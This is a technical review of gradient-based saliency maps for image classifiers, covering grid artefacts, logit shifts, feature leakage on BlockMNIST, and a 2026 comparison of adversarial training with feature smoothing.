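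An attacker can choose changes that exploit fine detail. If no pixel may change by more than 0.1, following the signs of the raw gradient raises the output by 0.4 per block. Following the filtered gradient raises the output by only 0.2, because this brightens the pixel that should become darker. Filtering, like SmoothGrad, can therefore hide a network's vulnerability to such changes.

Herdt and colleagues' attempts to remove the checkerboard also suggest that the network's sensitivity is uneven. They computed maps at hidden layers and tried three changes to the strided convolutions. First, they trained a smoother replacement for each layer. Second, they averaged four shifted copies of the gradient in the backward pass, which turns every value in the example's grid into 0.5. Third, they averaged the layer's outputs for four shifted inputs, which also changes the predictions.

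| Change | Pixel-to-pixel variation in gradient maps | ResNet-34 accuracy | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.3% | – | – |
| Trained replacement | −12.6% | 73.1% | +2.1% | +11.8% |
| Averaged backward pass | −19.5% | 73.3% | +0.8% | +16.2% |
| Averaged forward pass | −21.8% | 53.3% | −7.0% | +44.2% |

The insertion and deletion figures are for DeepLIFT, averaged over ImageNet networks and layers. All three changes made deletion worse. Herdt and colleagues suggest that strided convolutions make the original network rely more on some pixels than others, while the trained replacement uses pixels more evenly. The averaged backward pass gives the clearest comparison because it doesn't change the network's predictions. But its deletion score may be worse partly because maps that highlight scattered pixels tend to score better on deletion.

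### Patch patterns in vision transformers

For most methods, filtering helped the vision transformer less than ResNet-50. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's lack of max-pooling and strides. But a standard vision transformer first cuts the image into patches, typically of 16 × 16 pixels, and multiplies each patch by the same weights, which is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16. The resulting pattern can repeat 14 times across a 224-pixel image, while a two-pixel grid repeats 112 times, so a filter aimed at the finest detail may not remove the patch pattern.

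*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found such a pattern in maps of how the pixels of a training image influence a later prediction. The vision transformer's maps consistently showed visible patches, even when averaged over 20 noisy copies, which the researchers traced to the model's initial division of the image.

*One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) summed gradients over 1,000 images and found greater sensitivity at the centres of patches than at their edges. This difference grew gradually during training. The architecture sets the spacing of the grid, but training can determine the pattern within each patch.

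Nishankar and colleagues saw texture aligned with the attention windows in gradient maps of the Swin transformer, which processes an image in local windows. They present this as a visual observation and did not measure it. The square blocks in their Grad-CAM maps come instead from enlarging each cell of a 7 × 7 grid to 32 × 32 pixels.

### What "artefact" can mean for an exact derivative

A checkerboard in a raw gradient shows how the network responds to small changes in the input, where brightening one pixel can raise the logit and brightening its neighbour can lower it. It is not an artefact in the same sense as the blocks in a Grad-CAM map, which appear when the map is enlarged and suggest detail that the method never computed.

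Odena and colleagues call these patterns artefacts because some pixels affect the network much more than others "for no good reason". They do not deny that this sensitivity is real. They suggest it could make adversarial examples worse, but they did not test this.

A pattern in an exact derivative can properly be called an artefact if its position depends on the network's grid and not on the contents of the photograph. One test is to move the photograph by a pixel and see whether the pattern moves with it. Odena and colleagues found related evidence in DeepDream, a program that alters pictures by following a network's gradients. Shifting the picture relative to the network at each step cancelled part of the checkerboard.

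If the same pattern appears in an untrained network, that is useful evidence that the architecture causes it. But the definition can't require this, because the bright patch centres in vision transformers follow the grid even though they develop during training.

Researchers can reasonably average out a checkerboard pattern when the map is meant to show which part of an animal influenced the answer, if they report the filter and its cut-off. They should keep the pattern when the map is meant to show which small changes alter the output. Different pooling layers or strides could also make one robust model's gradients look cleaner than another's, regardless of what the models have learned, so the fairest comparison uses the same architecture for both.

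## Two tests of whether the raw gradient shows what a model uses

A raw-gradient control can show that clipping did not create a result, but it does not test whether the raw gradient reflects what the model uses. Two papers give reasons to doubt that it does. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) showed that class-score gradients can change completely while every prediction stays the same. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) found that the pixels with the largest gradients were the most informative ones in robust networks, but often not in standard networks.

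### The same function in every logit

As Lerma and Lucas pointed out, adding one function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The common factor cancels in the softmax:

exp(z_i + g) / Σ_j exp(z_j + g) = e^g · exp(z_i) / (e^g · Σ_j exp(z_j)) = y_i

However, the gradient of each logit changes from ∇z_i to ∇z_i + ∇g. Since g can be any function, it can add any pattern to a class-score map.

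For example, suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and logits 2a and −2a. The table shows the effect of adding g = 10b to both logits when class 1 is correct.

| | Original network | After adding 10b |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2a and −2a | 2a + 10b and −2a + 10b |
| Probability of class 1 | 1/(1 + e^(−4a)) | 1/(1 + e^(−4a)) |
| Gradient of the first logit | (2, 0) | (2, 10) |
| Loss gradient at a = 0.5 | (−0.48, 0) | (−0.48, 0) |

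In the second network, b looks five times as important as a, yet changing b never changes the prediction. The gradient is still correct, because the first logit does rise with b. But the second logit rises just as much, and the predicted class depends only on the difference between them, 4a. The gradient of that difference is (4, 0) in both networks.

The loss gradient doesn't change either. It is Σ_i (y_i − t_i) ∇z_i, and the probabilities y_i and the targets t_i each add up to 1, so the extra term is (1 − 1)∇g = 0.

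Adversarial training doesn't directly prevent such a shift, because it works through the loss, which the shift doesn't change. Two networks could therefore be equally robust and still have very different class-score maps. Liu and JaJa compared loss gradients, so a shift shared by all the logits can't explain their result.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet. Heatmaps computed from the altered network's logits and last convolution layer tended to be the same for every class, with the upper left corner highlighted. The alteration did not change heatmaps computed after the softmax.

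Training can have a similar effect. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) added a term to the training objective that pushed the input gradients towards an arbitrary set of pixels in the top left corner. The networks were as accurate as normally trained ones, but their gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps became uninformative. The logit shift guarantees identical predictions, but equal accuracy does not, so these networks may also have differed from normally trained ones in what they used.

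### Changing the loss gradient

Srinivas and Fleuret also showed that networks with almost equal losses can have very different loss gradients. They added a small, rapid wave, ε sin(mx), to the loss. This changes the loss by at most ε but can change its derivative by up to mε. For a one-pixel image with ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and the derivative by up to 10.

This objection is weaker than the logit shift because the losses are only approximately equal and the function has to be extremely rough. The wave in this example goes through about 1,600 cycles as the pixel goes from black to white. A limit on the size of the gradient around each image would rule out such a function, so the argument applies less to robust models.

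A more practical concern is that a confident prediction has a small loss gradient, which random effects of training can easily dominate, as Srinivas and Fleuret point out.

### The implicit density model

If class-score gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that those of ordinary networks have any recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret proposed an explanation based on a second way of reading the logits, as a probability density over images and classes:

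p(x, i) = exp(z_i(x)) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Dividing p(x, i) by its sum over all classes gives back the softmax, so this reading is consistent with the network's predictions. If the classes are equally common, then

∇z_i(x) = ∇ log p(x | i).

The class-score gradient points in the direction that makes the image more typical of class i, according to a density the network was not trained to learn.

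Taking the logarithm of the softmax splits this gradient into two parts:

∇z_i = ∇ log y_i + ∇ log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The first part shows what makes class i more probable than the other classes. The second shows what makes the image more probable regardless of its class. Adding the same function to every logit changes only this second part. For the altered two-input network at a = 0.5, the split is (2, 10) = (0.48, 0) + (1.52, 10), so most of the map is unrelated to the choice between the classes.

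Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that gradients look structured when the implied density resembles the real distribution of images. They tested this by training ResNet-18 networks in four ways on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One way was score matching, which brings the gradient of the implied log-density closer to the gradient of the real log-density. The real gradient is unknown, but the objective can be rewritten to use only the network's first and second derivatives. Anti-score-matching pushes the second derivatives in the opposite direction, and the last method penalises the length of the gradient.

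To examine what each implied density captured, they started from random inputs and followed the gradient to raise a class's logit. They then tested whether a separately trained network could recognise the class in the resulting inputs.

| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Penalty on gradient length | 76.60% | 80.07% |
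| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The gradient maps followed the same pattern. Those from score matching and the length penalty aligned best with the images, and those from anti-score-matching were the noisiest. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since the network trained with anti-score-matching was more accurate than the one trained with score matching.

However, the score-matching objective contains a penalty on the gradient's length, and that penalty alone gave the most recognisable images. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of a better density from that of a smoother function. The standard network also assigned a higher density to noisy images than to real ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its implied density matches that of real photographs. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training should produce any match.

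They also ranked each image's pixels by each of the four networks' gradients in turn, replaced the lowest-ranked pixels with the image's mean value, and measured the standard network's accuracy. The gradients from the score-matching and length-penalty networks were better than the standard network's own gradients at identifying pixels it could do without. This bears directly on the use of the raw gradient as a reference, because another network's gradient can't be a more accurate derivative of the standard network.

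Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using class-score gradients to interpret classifiers. They recommend using networks trained with score matching or a length penalty if there is no alternative to these gradients. They also say deletion tests should record changes in probability or accuracy, because a change in one logit reflects the implied density as well as the decision.

### DiffROAR

Shah and colleagues asked a more empirical question: are pixels with large gradients more relevant to the prediction than pixels with small ones? Their measure, DiffROAR, extends an earlier test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. They then make two versions of the dataset, one that keeps only the top k per cent of pixels and one that keeps only the bottom k per cent, and train a new network on each:

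DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

If the new networks reach 70 and 55 per cent, the DiffROAR score is 15 percentage points. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the pixels with small gradients were more informative. Because the measure uses only the order of the absolute values, clipping and rescaling would hardly affect it.

Shah and colleagues tested fully connected networks on SVHN (images of house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST, and ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a set of 80,000 photographs in ten broad classes. They averaged each result over five runs.

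| Network | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SVHN | Positive | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | Mostly no better than random | Positive |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-10 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| DenseNet-121, k = 20% | About −5 points | About 15 points |
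| Inception v3, k = 20% | About 2 points | About 15 points |
| VGG-11, k = 20% | About 1 point | About 15 points |

Stronger attacks during training increased DiffROAR on all four datasets. The loss gradients of the ResNets gave similar results, with negative values for the standard models when k was below 30 per cent. The logit shift doesn't affect the loss gradient, so it can't be the whole problem.

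DiffROAR assumes that a retrained network learns the same features as the original. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the measure is useless when every pixel carries the same information. The assumption matters in the example from Tsipras and colleagues, where the standard classifier uses 10,000 weak features and ignores the one strong feature, and its gradient shows exactly that. A new classifier trained on the top 10 per cent of features would get 1,000 weak ones and be right about 83 per cent of the time. One trained on the bottom 10 per cent would get the strong feature and be right at least 95 per cent of the time. DiffROAR would therefore be about −12 points or lower, even though the map is perfectly faithful.

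A negative score thus shows that the gradient ranks informative pixels badly. The gradient may not show what the model uses, or the model itself may use less informative pixels. To tell which, researchers have to know what the model uses.

### BlockMNIST

Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which only one half of each image contains information about the class. Each image consists of two 28 × 28 blocks stacked in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains the same square pattern of lines in every image.

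Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99 per cent of test images correctly. When Shah and colleagues blanked out the null block, almost no predictions changed, so the networks were choosing the class from the digit. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted almost only the digit. The results were similar with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

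Shah and colleagues suspected that the standard gradient highlights places where a digit appears in other images, which they called feature leakage. To test this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top. The gradients of standard networks then highlighted the digit and left the null block dark. These networks had evidently learned to rely on the top block, because their accuracy dropped to about 55 per cent when the digit was at the bottom.

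The derivative is correct even when leakage occurs. If changing pixels in the null block to look more like part of a 1 would raise the logit for 1, the derivative there should not be zero. The map shows where a change could matter, but a reader who wants to know what decided this prediction may conclude that the network relied on the square pattern.

The same leakage appeared in SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. Occlusion uses no derivatives, so its leakage suggests that covering part of the null block does change the standard network's output somewhat, although it rarely changes the predicted class. Some of the gradient in the null block may therefore reflect a real influence on the logit.

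Shah and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that the gradients keep random patterns from before training. Gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and were uncorrelated with them.

### Why robust training suppresses leakage

The theory of feature leakage uses a simpler dataset. In its smallest version, an image is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five equals the label, which is +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero, so the last five never contain any information.

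Shah and colleagues studied infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. If training converges, such a network becomes a max-margin classifier, which makes its least certain correct answer as certain as possible for a given size of weights. They proved that at least one max-margin classifier has a loss gradient that is equally large at all five informative positions and zero at the other five, whichever position holds the signal. The proof doesn't rule out max-margin classifiers with different gradients, but trained networks with 10,000 hidden units showed the gradient pattern it describes.

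Two simple functions show why robustness matters. One adds the first five numbers. The other first applies h(t) = ReLU(t − 0.5) − ReLU(−t − 0.5) to each number, setting any between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero, and then adds the results. Suppose the third number is +1 and an attacker can change every number by up to 0.35.

| | Plain sum | Sum after applying h |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the original list | 1 | 0.5 |
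| Output after the worst attack | −0.75 | 0.15 |
| Gradient at the first five positions | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |

Both functions classify every unaltered list correctly. The plain sum is easy to attack because small changes at the four empty positions add up. A robust function's output must not depend on such changes, so its derivative at those positions is zero. In the experiments, a network trained against attacks of exactly this size highlighted only the position of the signal.

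The example also fits the theory of Lunk and colleagues that adversarial training favours gradients with a small L1 norm. When scaled to output 1, the plain sum has a gradient with an L1 norm of 5, compared with 2 for the other function.

Both gradients are exact. They differ because the functions respond differently to lists that do not occur in the data. Robust training removes the network's response to changes outside the signal, which makes the gradient a better guide to the signal.

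### Simulations with simple and complex rules

BlockMNIST has one object that matters and one that doesn't. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested rules that involve several objects. Their images are 64 × 64 pixels with up to three white objects at random positions on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. By choosing how the labels depend on these objects, they trained networks to follow known rules:

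- Under a simple rule, one object decides the class. For example, the answer is 1 if the large box is present and 0 if it isn't.
- Under a complex rule, several objects interact. For example, if the large box is present, the answer depends on whether the small box is there too. If the large box is absent, the answer depends on the letter.

They checked that the networks had learned the rules by testing them on new images with every combination of objects used in training. Accuracy was at least 90 per cent for each combination and usually close to 100.

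They measured how much of each map's total saliency fell on the relevant objects, and counted more than half as a success. Under simple rules, most methods passed on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation did not. Every method did worse under complex rules. The share on relevant objects also fell as more objects appeared in the image, even when the rule stayed the same.

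Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar then repeated the tests on robust models, measuring how much the brightest part of each map overlapped with the relevant objects. Under simple rules, robust training improved the results for the gradient and SmoothGrad, in line with the findings on BlockMNIST. Under complex rules, performance still dropped for every method. Robust training seems to help the gradient single out one relevant object, but it doesn't make the gradient reliably show how several objects combine.

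The gradient may have done poorly partly because of how the score treats absent objects. If the large box is present and the small box is missing, the answer depends on that absence, but the correct map in this test contains only the large box. A gradient that marked places where a small box would change the answer would lose points. Because the boxes can appear anywhere, those marks could cover much of the black background.

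### Later work on feature leakage

In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) saw the same leakage into the null block when they trained standard networks on BlockMNIST. They reduced it by penalizing ∇ log Σ_j exp(z_j), the part of the class-score gradient common to all classes. In their experiments, this worked better than penalizing the ordinary input gradient.

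Their result connects the two criticisms of the raw gradient, since adding the same function to all the logits changes exactly this part. But the shared part can't account for all leakage, because the theorem of Shah and colleagues concerns the loss gradient of a network with only one logit.

Srinivas and colleagues tested a similar idea without using maps. They added a letter A to MNIST images as a distractor, then added noise to either the digit or the letter and measured how much the output changed. The standard network's output already changed less with noise on the letter than with noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger for the robust network. This supports the view that robust training changes how the network responds to irrelevant regions, not just how the gradient looks.

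Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, object to tests that rely on the design of the dataset to infer what a network uses. They trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data while using only the objects at the edge. They therefore set the weights of their own test networks by hand.

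The objection is weaker against BlockMNIST and the simulations with boxes, because the researchers checked the networks' behaviour as well as their accuracy. But those checks only test whole objects, so they can't show whether a network recognises a 0 by its entire outline or by one part of the curve.

One of the hand-built networks also shows why the choice of output matters. It counts the pixels of each colour and predicts the most common one. The logit for red depends only on red pixels, but the probability of red also falls when there are more blue ones. A faithful map for "red" should therefore include the blue pixels only if it is meant to explain the probability.

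### When the raw gradient can serve as a reference

The raw gradient is the right reference for checking the effects of clipping, smoothing or a changed backward rule, because those steps alter it. It is also the right reference for how very small changes to the image affect a stated output. If the question is why the network preferred one class to another, that output should be the loss, a log-probability or the difference between two logits, not a single logit.

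The raw gradient is a poor reference for which part of an image decided a prediction, at least in standard models. Researchers can check whether a prediction depends on a region by changing that region, as Shah and colleagues did when they blanked out the null block. If the gradient is strong in a region that the prediction doesn't need, another map that leaves the region dark is not necessarily wrong.

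On BlockMNIST, the standard and robust models both chose the class from the digit, but only the robust model's gradient made this clear. Someone who saw only the maps might conclude that the standard model relied on the square pattern and the robust model had learned to ignore it. The maps differ because the models respond differently to small changes in the input, which is not evidence that they base their predictions on different objects.

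The same problem can affect a comparison of two robust models. DiffROAR rose with the strength of the attacks used in training, so one robust model's gradient can be more informative than another's even if both rely on the same parts of the image. A raw-gradient control can't detect this. To claim that one model relies more on the object, researchers would also have to alter the object and the background separately and compare how each model's predictions change.

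## Adversarial training and feature smoothing compared in 2026

A researcher who wants cleaner saliency maps can process the gradient or train the network to have cleaner gradients. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) changed the training because sparsifying a finished map often makes it much less faithful to the original gradient. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) examined the effect of training by keeping the saliency method fixed while comparing a standard model, an adversarially trained model, and an adversarially trained model with a smoothing block inside the network.

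The study mainly uses the raw gradient of the predicted class's logit, and it repeats the measurements with integrated gradients. Two of its three models are robust, so it is also relevant to whether one robust model is more interpretable than another.

### The smoothing block

The block takes the feature maps A from a convolution layer, blurs each one with a Gaussian filter G, mixes the blurred maps with a 1 × 1 convolution, and adds the result to the originals:

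SmoothBlock(A) = A + Conv₁ₓ₁(G(A))

The filter is fixed and covers 3 × 3 positions, while the network learns the mixing weights. Bhusal and colleagues placed a single smoothing block after the first convolutional or residual block.

Suppose a feature map contains the row (0, 0, 9, 0, 0), the filter averages three neighbouring values, and the mixing weight is 0.5. Blurring gives (0, 3, 3, 3, 0), and the block adds half of this to the original row to get (0, 1.5, 10.5, 1.5, 0). The backward pass spreads the gradient over neighbouring positions in the same way. The resulting map is the exact derivative of a network that contains the blur, whereas FORGrad filters the gradient of a finished network.

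The block can also sharpen a peak instead of smoothing it, because the mixing weights can be negative. A weight of −0.5, for example, would turn the same row into (0, −1.5, 7.5, −1.5, 0). In the examples that Bhusal and colleagues show, however, the feature maps became less noisy.

Researchers first used similar blocks to improve robustness. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* reports that adversarially trained networks with such blocks reached 55.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet under a ten-step PGD attack, compared with 27.9 per cent for earlier work.

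### Curvature and stability

To explain why training should affect stability, Bhusal and colleagues analyse a one-layer model, f(x) = H(w·x), where w is a list of weights and H is a smooth function. Its gradient is H′(w·x)w. When the image changes from x to x′, the gradient changes by

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ = |H′(w·x′) − H′(w·x)| · ‖w‖.

The slope H′ can change by at most max|H″| times the change in w·x, and w·x can change by at most ‖w‖ times the length of the change in x. Together these give

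‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖.

H″ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope of H changes. For H(s) = s² and w = (3, 4), the curvature is 2 and the length of w is 5, so an input change of length 0.1 can change the gradient by at most 2 × 25 × 0.1 = 5. The gradient changes by the full 5 if the input moves along w, and doesn't change if the input moves at right angles to w. The corresponding bound for integrated gradients also depends on the largest slope and the distance from the baseline.

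The bound is only a loose guide to deep networks, where the map's pattern can change. In the one-layer model, every gradient is a multiple of w, so the map can only become stronger, weaker or inverted. The slope of a ReLU also jumps, so its curvature has no finite maximum.

### Accuracy of the three models

Bhusal and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

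| Accuracy | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, unaltered images | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, under attack | 9.5% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered images | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| ImageNette, unaltered images | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette, under attack | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |

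Smoothing made little difference to accuracy under attack. The ImageNette models are hardly robust, although adversarial training lowered their ordinary accuracy by 25.5 points.

### The Gini index of sparsity

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, proposed the Gini index as a measure of how sparse a saliency map is, and published the final version of the paper in 2020. They take the absolute values of the map, sort them from smallest to largest and compute

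G = 1 − 2 Σ_k (v_(k) / ‖v‖₁) · (d − k + 0.5)/d,

where d is the number of values, v_(k) is the k-th smallest and ‖v‖₁ is their sum. The index is 0 when all the values are equal. When only one differs from zero it is 1 − 1/d, which for an image is almost 1.

For the values 1, 1, 1 and 9, the factors (d − k + 0.5)/d are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The weighted sum is 3, a quarter of the total of 12, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Multiplying the map by a constant doesn't change the index, but other processing can change it greatly:

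| Processing | Values | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 9 | 0.50 |
| Cap at 3 | 1, 1, 1, 3 | 0.25 |
| Rescale from minimum–maximum to 0–1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.75 |

Chalasani and colleagues also explain why training against attacks on every pixel should raise the index. They prove that in a one-layer model, under certain conditions, an average training step shrinks a feature's weight if the strength of its association with the correct label is smaller than the attack limit, ε. With ε = 0.1, a feature of strength 0.03 loses weight and so fades from the map, while one of strength 0.5 can gain weight.

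For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. With integrated gradients, adversarial training raised the index by 0.06 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.081 on CIFAR-10. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights raised it by only 0.008 and 0.022, so sparse maps are not simply a result of sparse weights.

### Sparsity and output stability

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that a map should be free to change when the model's behaviour changes. Their relative output stability (ROS) therefore compares the change in the map with the change in the logits:

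ROS = max over x′ of ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖z(x) − z(x′)‖, ε_min)

Here e is the map, z is the list of logits, and x′ ranges over nearby images with the same predicted class. The small number ε_min prevents division by zero. The score is the largest relative change in the map per unit of change in the logits, so a lower score means a more stable map.

Bhusal and colleagues averaged both measures over 1,000 test images that all three models classified correctly.

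| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw gradient, Gini (higher is sparser)** | | | |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| **Raw gradient, ROS (lower is more stable)** | | | |
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

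Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on the first two datasets and slightly sparser on ImageNette. The attacks used in training could change each pixel by 0.1 on the first two but only by 1/255, or about 0.004, on ImageNette, which may explain the difference. Integrated gradients also became sparser on all three.

Adversarial training worsened relative output stability (ROS) in every case, and Bhusal and colleagues conclude that it trades output stability for sparsity. Feature smoothing recovered about two thirds of the lost stability on Fashion-MNIST and four fifths on ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10.

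Part of this trade-off may come from the ROS formula, which divides the change at each pixel by that pixel's original value, so pixels with values near zero can dominate the score. Suppose every value in the map (2, 4) changes by 0.1 and the logits change by 0.5. The relative changes are 0.05 and 0.025, and the score is about 0.11. For the sparser map (0.01, 4), the same changes give relative changes of 10 and 0.025 and a score of about 20. Sparse maps have many values near zero, so their ROS can be worse even when the map changes by the same amount.

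ROS also depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing every logit by 10 makes ROS ten times as high without affecting the predictions or the relative changes in the map. Robust models tend to respond less to small changes in the image, so a higher ROS could mean that the map changes more or that the logits change less. Reporting the two parts of the ratio separately would show which.

The size of the differences is also unclear. Agarwal and colleagues plot the logarithm of the score, but Bhusal and colleagues' formula has no logarithm. The rise from 2.33 to 2.55 is 9 per cent if these are plain scores and 25 per cent if they are natural logarithms.

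### Noise and faithfulness

Bhusal and colleagues measured stability to input changes by adding random noise to each image without changing the predicted class, then computing the structural similarity between the original and noisy images' saliency maps. The standard models' maps were the least stable on all three datasets. Adversarial training improved stability, and smoothing improved it further, most clearly on ImageNette.

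They measured faithfulness with ROAD, a deletion test that replaces the highest-scoring pixels with noisy estimates based on their surroundings. The score is the average drop in the model's output, so higher scores are better.

| ROAD score | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, raw gradient | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, raw gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
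| ImageNette, raw gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette, integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Smoothing raised all three scores for the raw gradient but lowered two of the three for integrated gradients. These scores are only weak evidence that smoothing harms faithfulness, and the only sizeable gain was for the raw gradient on ImageNette.

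As in other deletion tests, each score also depends on how the model being tested reacts to missing pixels. Removing pixels in random order would give a baseline for each model. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), such tests are also sensitive to how many pixels they remove at once, what replaces them, and whether they track the predicted class or the correct one.

### The study with 65 participants

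Bhusal and colleagues showed raw-gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated 60 maps, three for each of 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The students did not know which model each map came from.

| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
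| The map gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Based on the map, I trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Students described the maps from standard models as too noisy and those from adversarially trained models as sharper but incomplete. Smoothing clearly made the maps easier to understand but raised trust by only 0.06 points.

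The students trusted the standard models' classifications least, although those models classified about 90 per cent of images in these datasets correctly, compared with about 80 per cent for the robust models. Someone who used the maps to decide which model to rely on for ordinary images would choose the less accurate one.

### How well the design isolates training

Using one saliency method for all the models rules out the method as the cause of differences between their maps. Using only images that every model classifies correctly avoids comparing one model's successes with another's failures, which distorted the comparison of heartbeat classifiers.

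On ImageNette, this selection can keep at most 66.6 per cent of the test images, and they are probably the easier ones. The models also differ so much in accuracy that they may recognise the same image in different ways. Sparser gradients, at least, don't require a loss of accuracy. Lunk and colleagues found that networks trained against weak attacks were about as accurate as standard ones but had noticeably sparser gradients.

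The smoothing block adds learned weights as well as a blur filter. Testing the block without the filter would separate their effects, and testing a standard model with the full block would show whether smoothing helps without adversarial training.

Bhusal and colleagues report no variation between training runs, but their comparison of filters gives a hint of it. They describe computing the Gaussian's standard deviation from the width of the input image. For a 32-pixel image the formula gives 5.15, which is so wide for a 3 × 3 filter that all nine weights lie between 0.110 and 0.114. A mean filter gives every position a weight of 0.111. Networks with the two filters should therefore behave almost identically, yet their stability scores differ:

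| ROS | Adversarial, no smoothing | Gaussian filter | Mean filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, raw gradient | 13.12 | 11.77 | 12.16 |
| CIFAR-10, raw gradient | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.59 |
| ImageNette, raw gradient | 2.88 | 2.77 | 2.52 |
| Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients | 9.19 | 8.56 | 10.18 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 4.48 | 4.36 | 4.60 |
| ImageNette, integrated gradients | 5.60 | 5.57 | 5.03 |

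In five of the six rows, the gap between the two filters is larger than the improvement from the Gaussian filter. Only the raw gradient on Fashion-MNIST shows a clear benefit from smoothing. This reading assumes the code follows the description. If the code used the filter's width instead, the standard deviation would be 0.8 and the two filters would differ meaningfully.

Two other details suggest caution. For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, the paper gives the smoothed model's ROS as 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another. The standard model's score is 4.25, so the smoothed model is less stable than the standard one by the first figure and more stable by the second. Moving the block deeper into the CIFAR-10 network left ROS 0.23 or 0.24 above the standard model's, slightly worse than the increase of 0.22 without smoothing.

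The rise in sparsity on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 is much better supported, because it is large and agrees with the results of Lunk and colleagues, which hardly varied between training runs.

### What a raw-gradient control would add

The appendix describes taking absolute values before computing the Gini index and mentions no clipping or rescaling before any of the scores. If neither was applied, the sparsity results describe the absolute values of the raw gradient, and a control for clipping would add nothing. An explicit statement of whether the gradients were clipped would be useful, because capping the largest value can halve the index.

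A control matters more for structural similarity because, as in the earlier clipping example, a few outliers can make unrelated maps seem similar. Sparse maps have many nearly flat areas, so sparsity could explain some of the robust models' advantage under noise. Repeating the measurement on unprocessed, rescaled and clipped maps would show whether the three models still rank in the same order. Bansal and colleagues also found that robust models' maps were more stable by rank correlation, which supports the result for adversarial training but not for smoothing.

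The students rated pictures of the gradients, and those pictures vary with the display rule. Capping values at the 99th percentile, for instance, can brighten the faint background of one model's map more than another's. Showing the same gradients under two display rules would test whether the preference for smoothing depends on the display.

### Traffic signs and the limits of the Gini index

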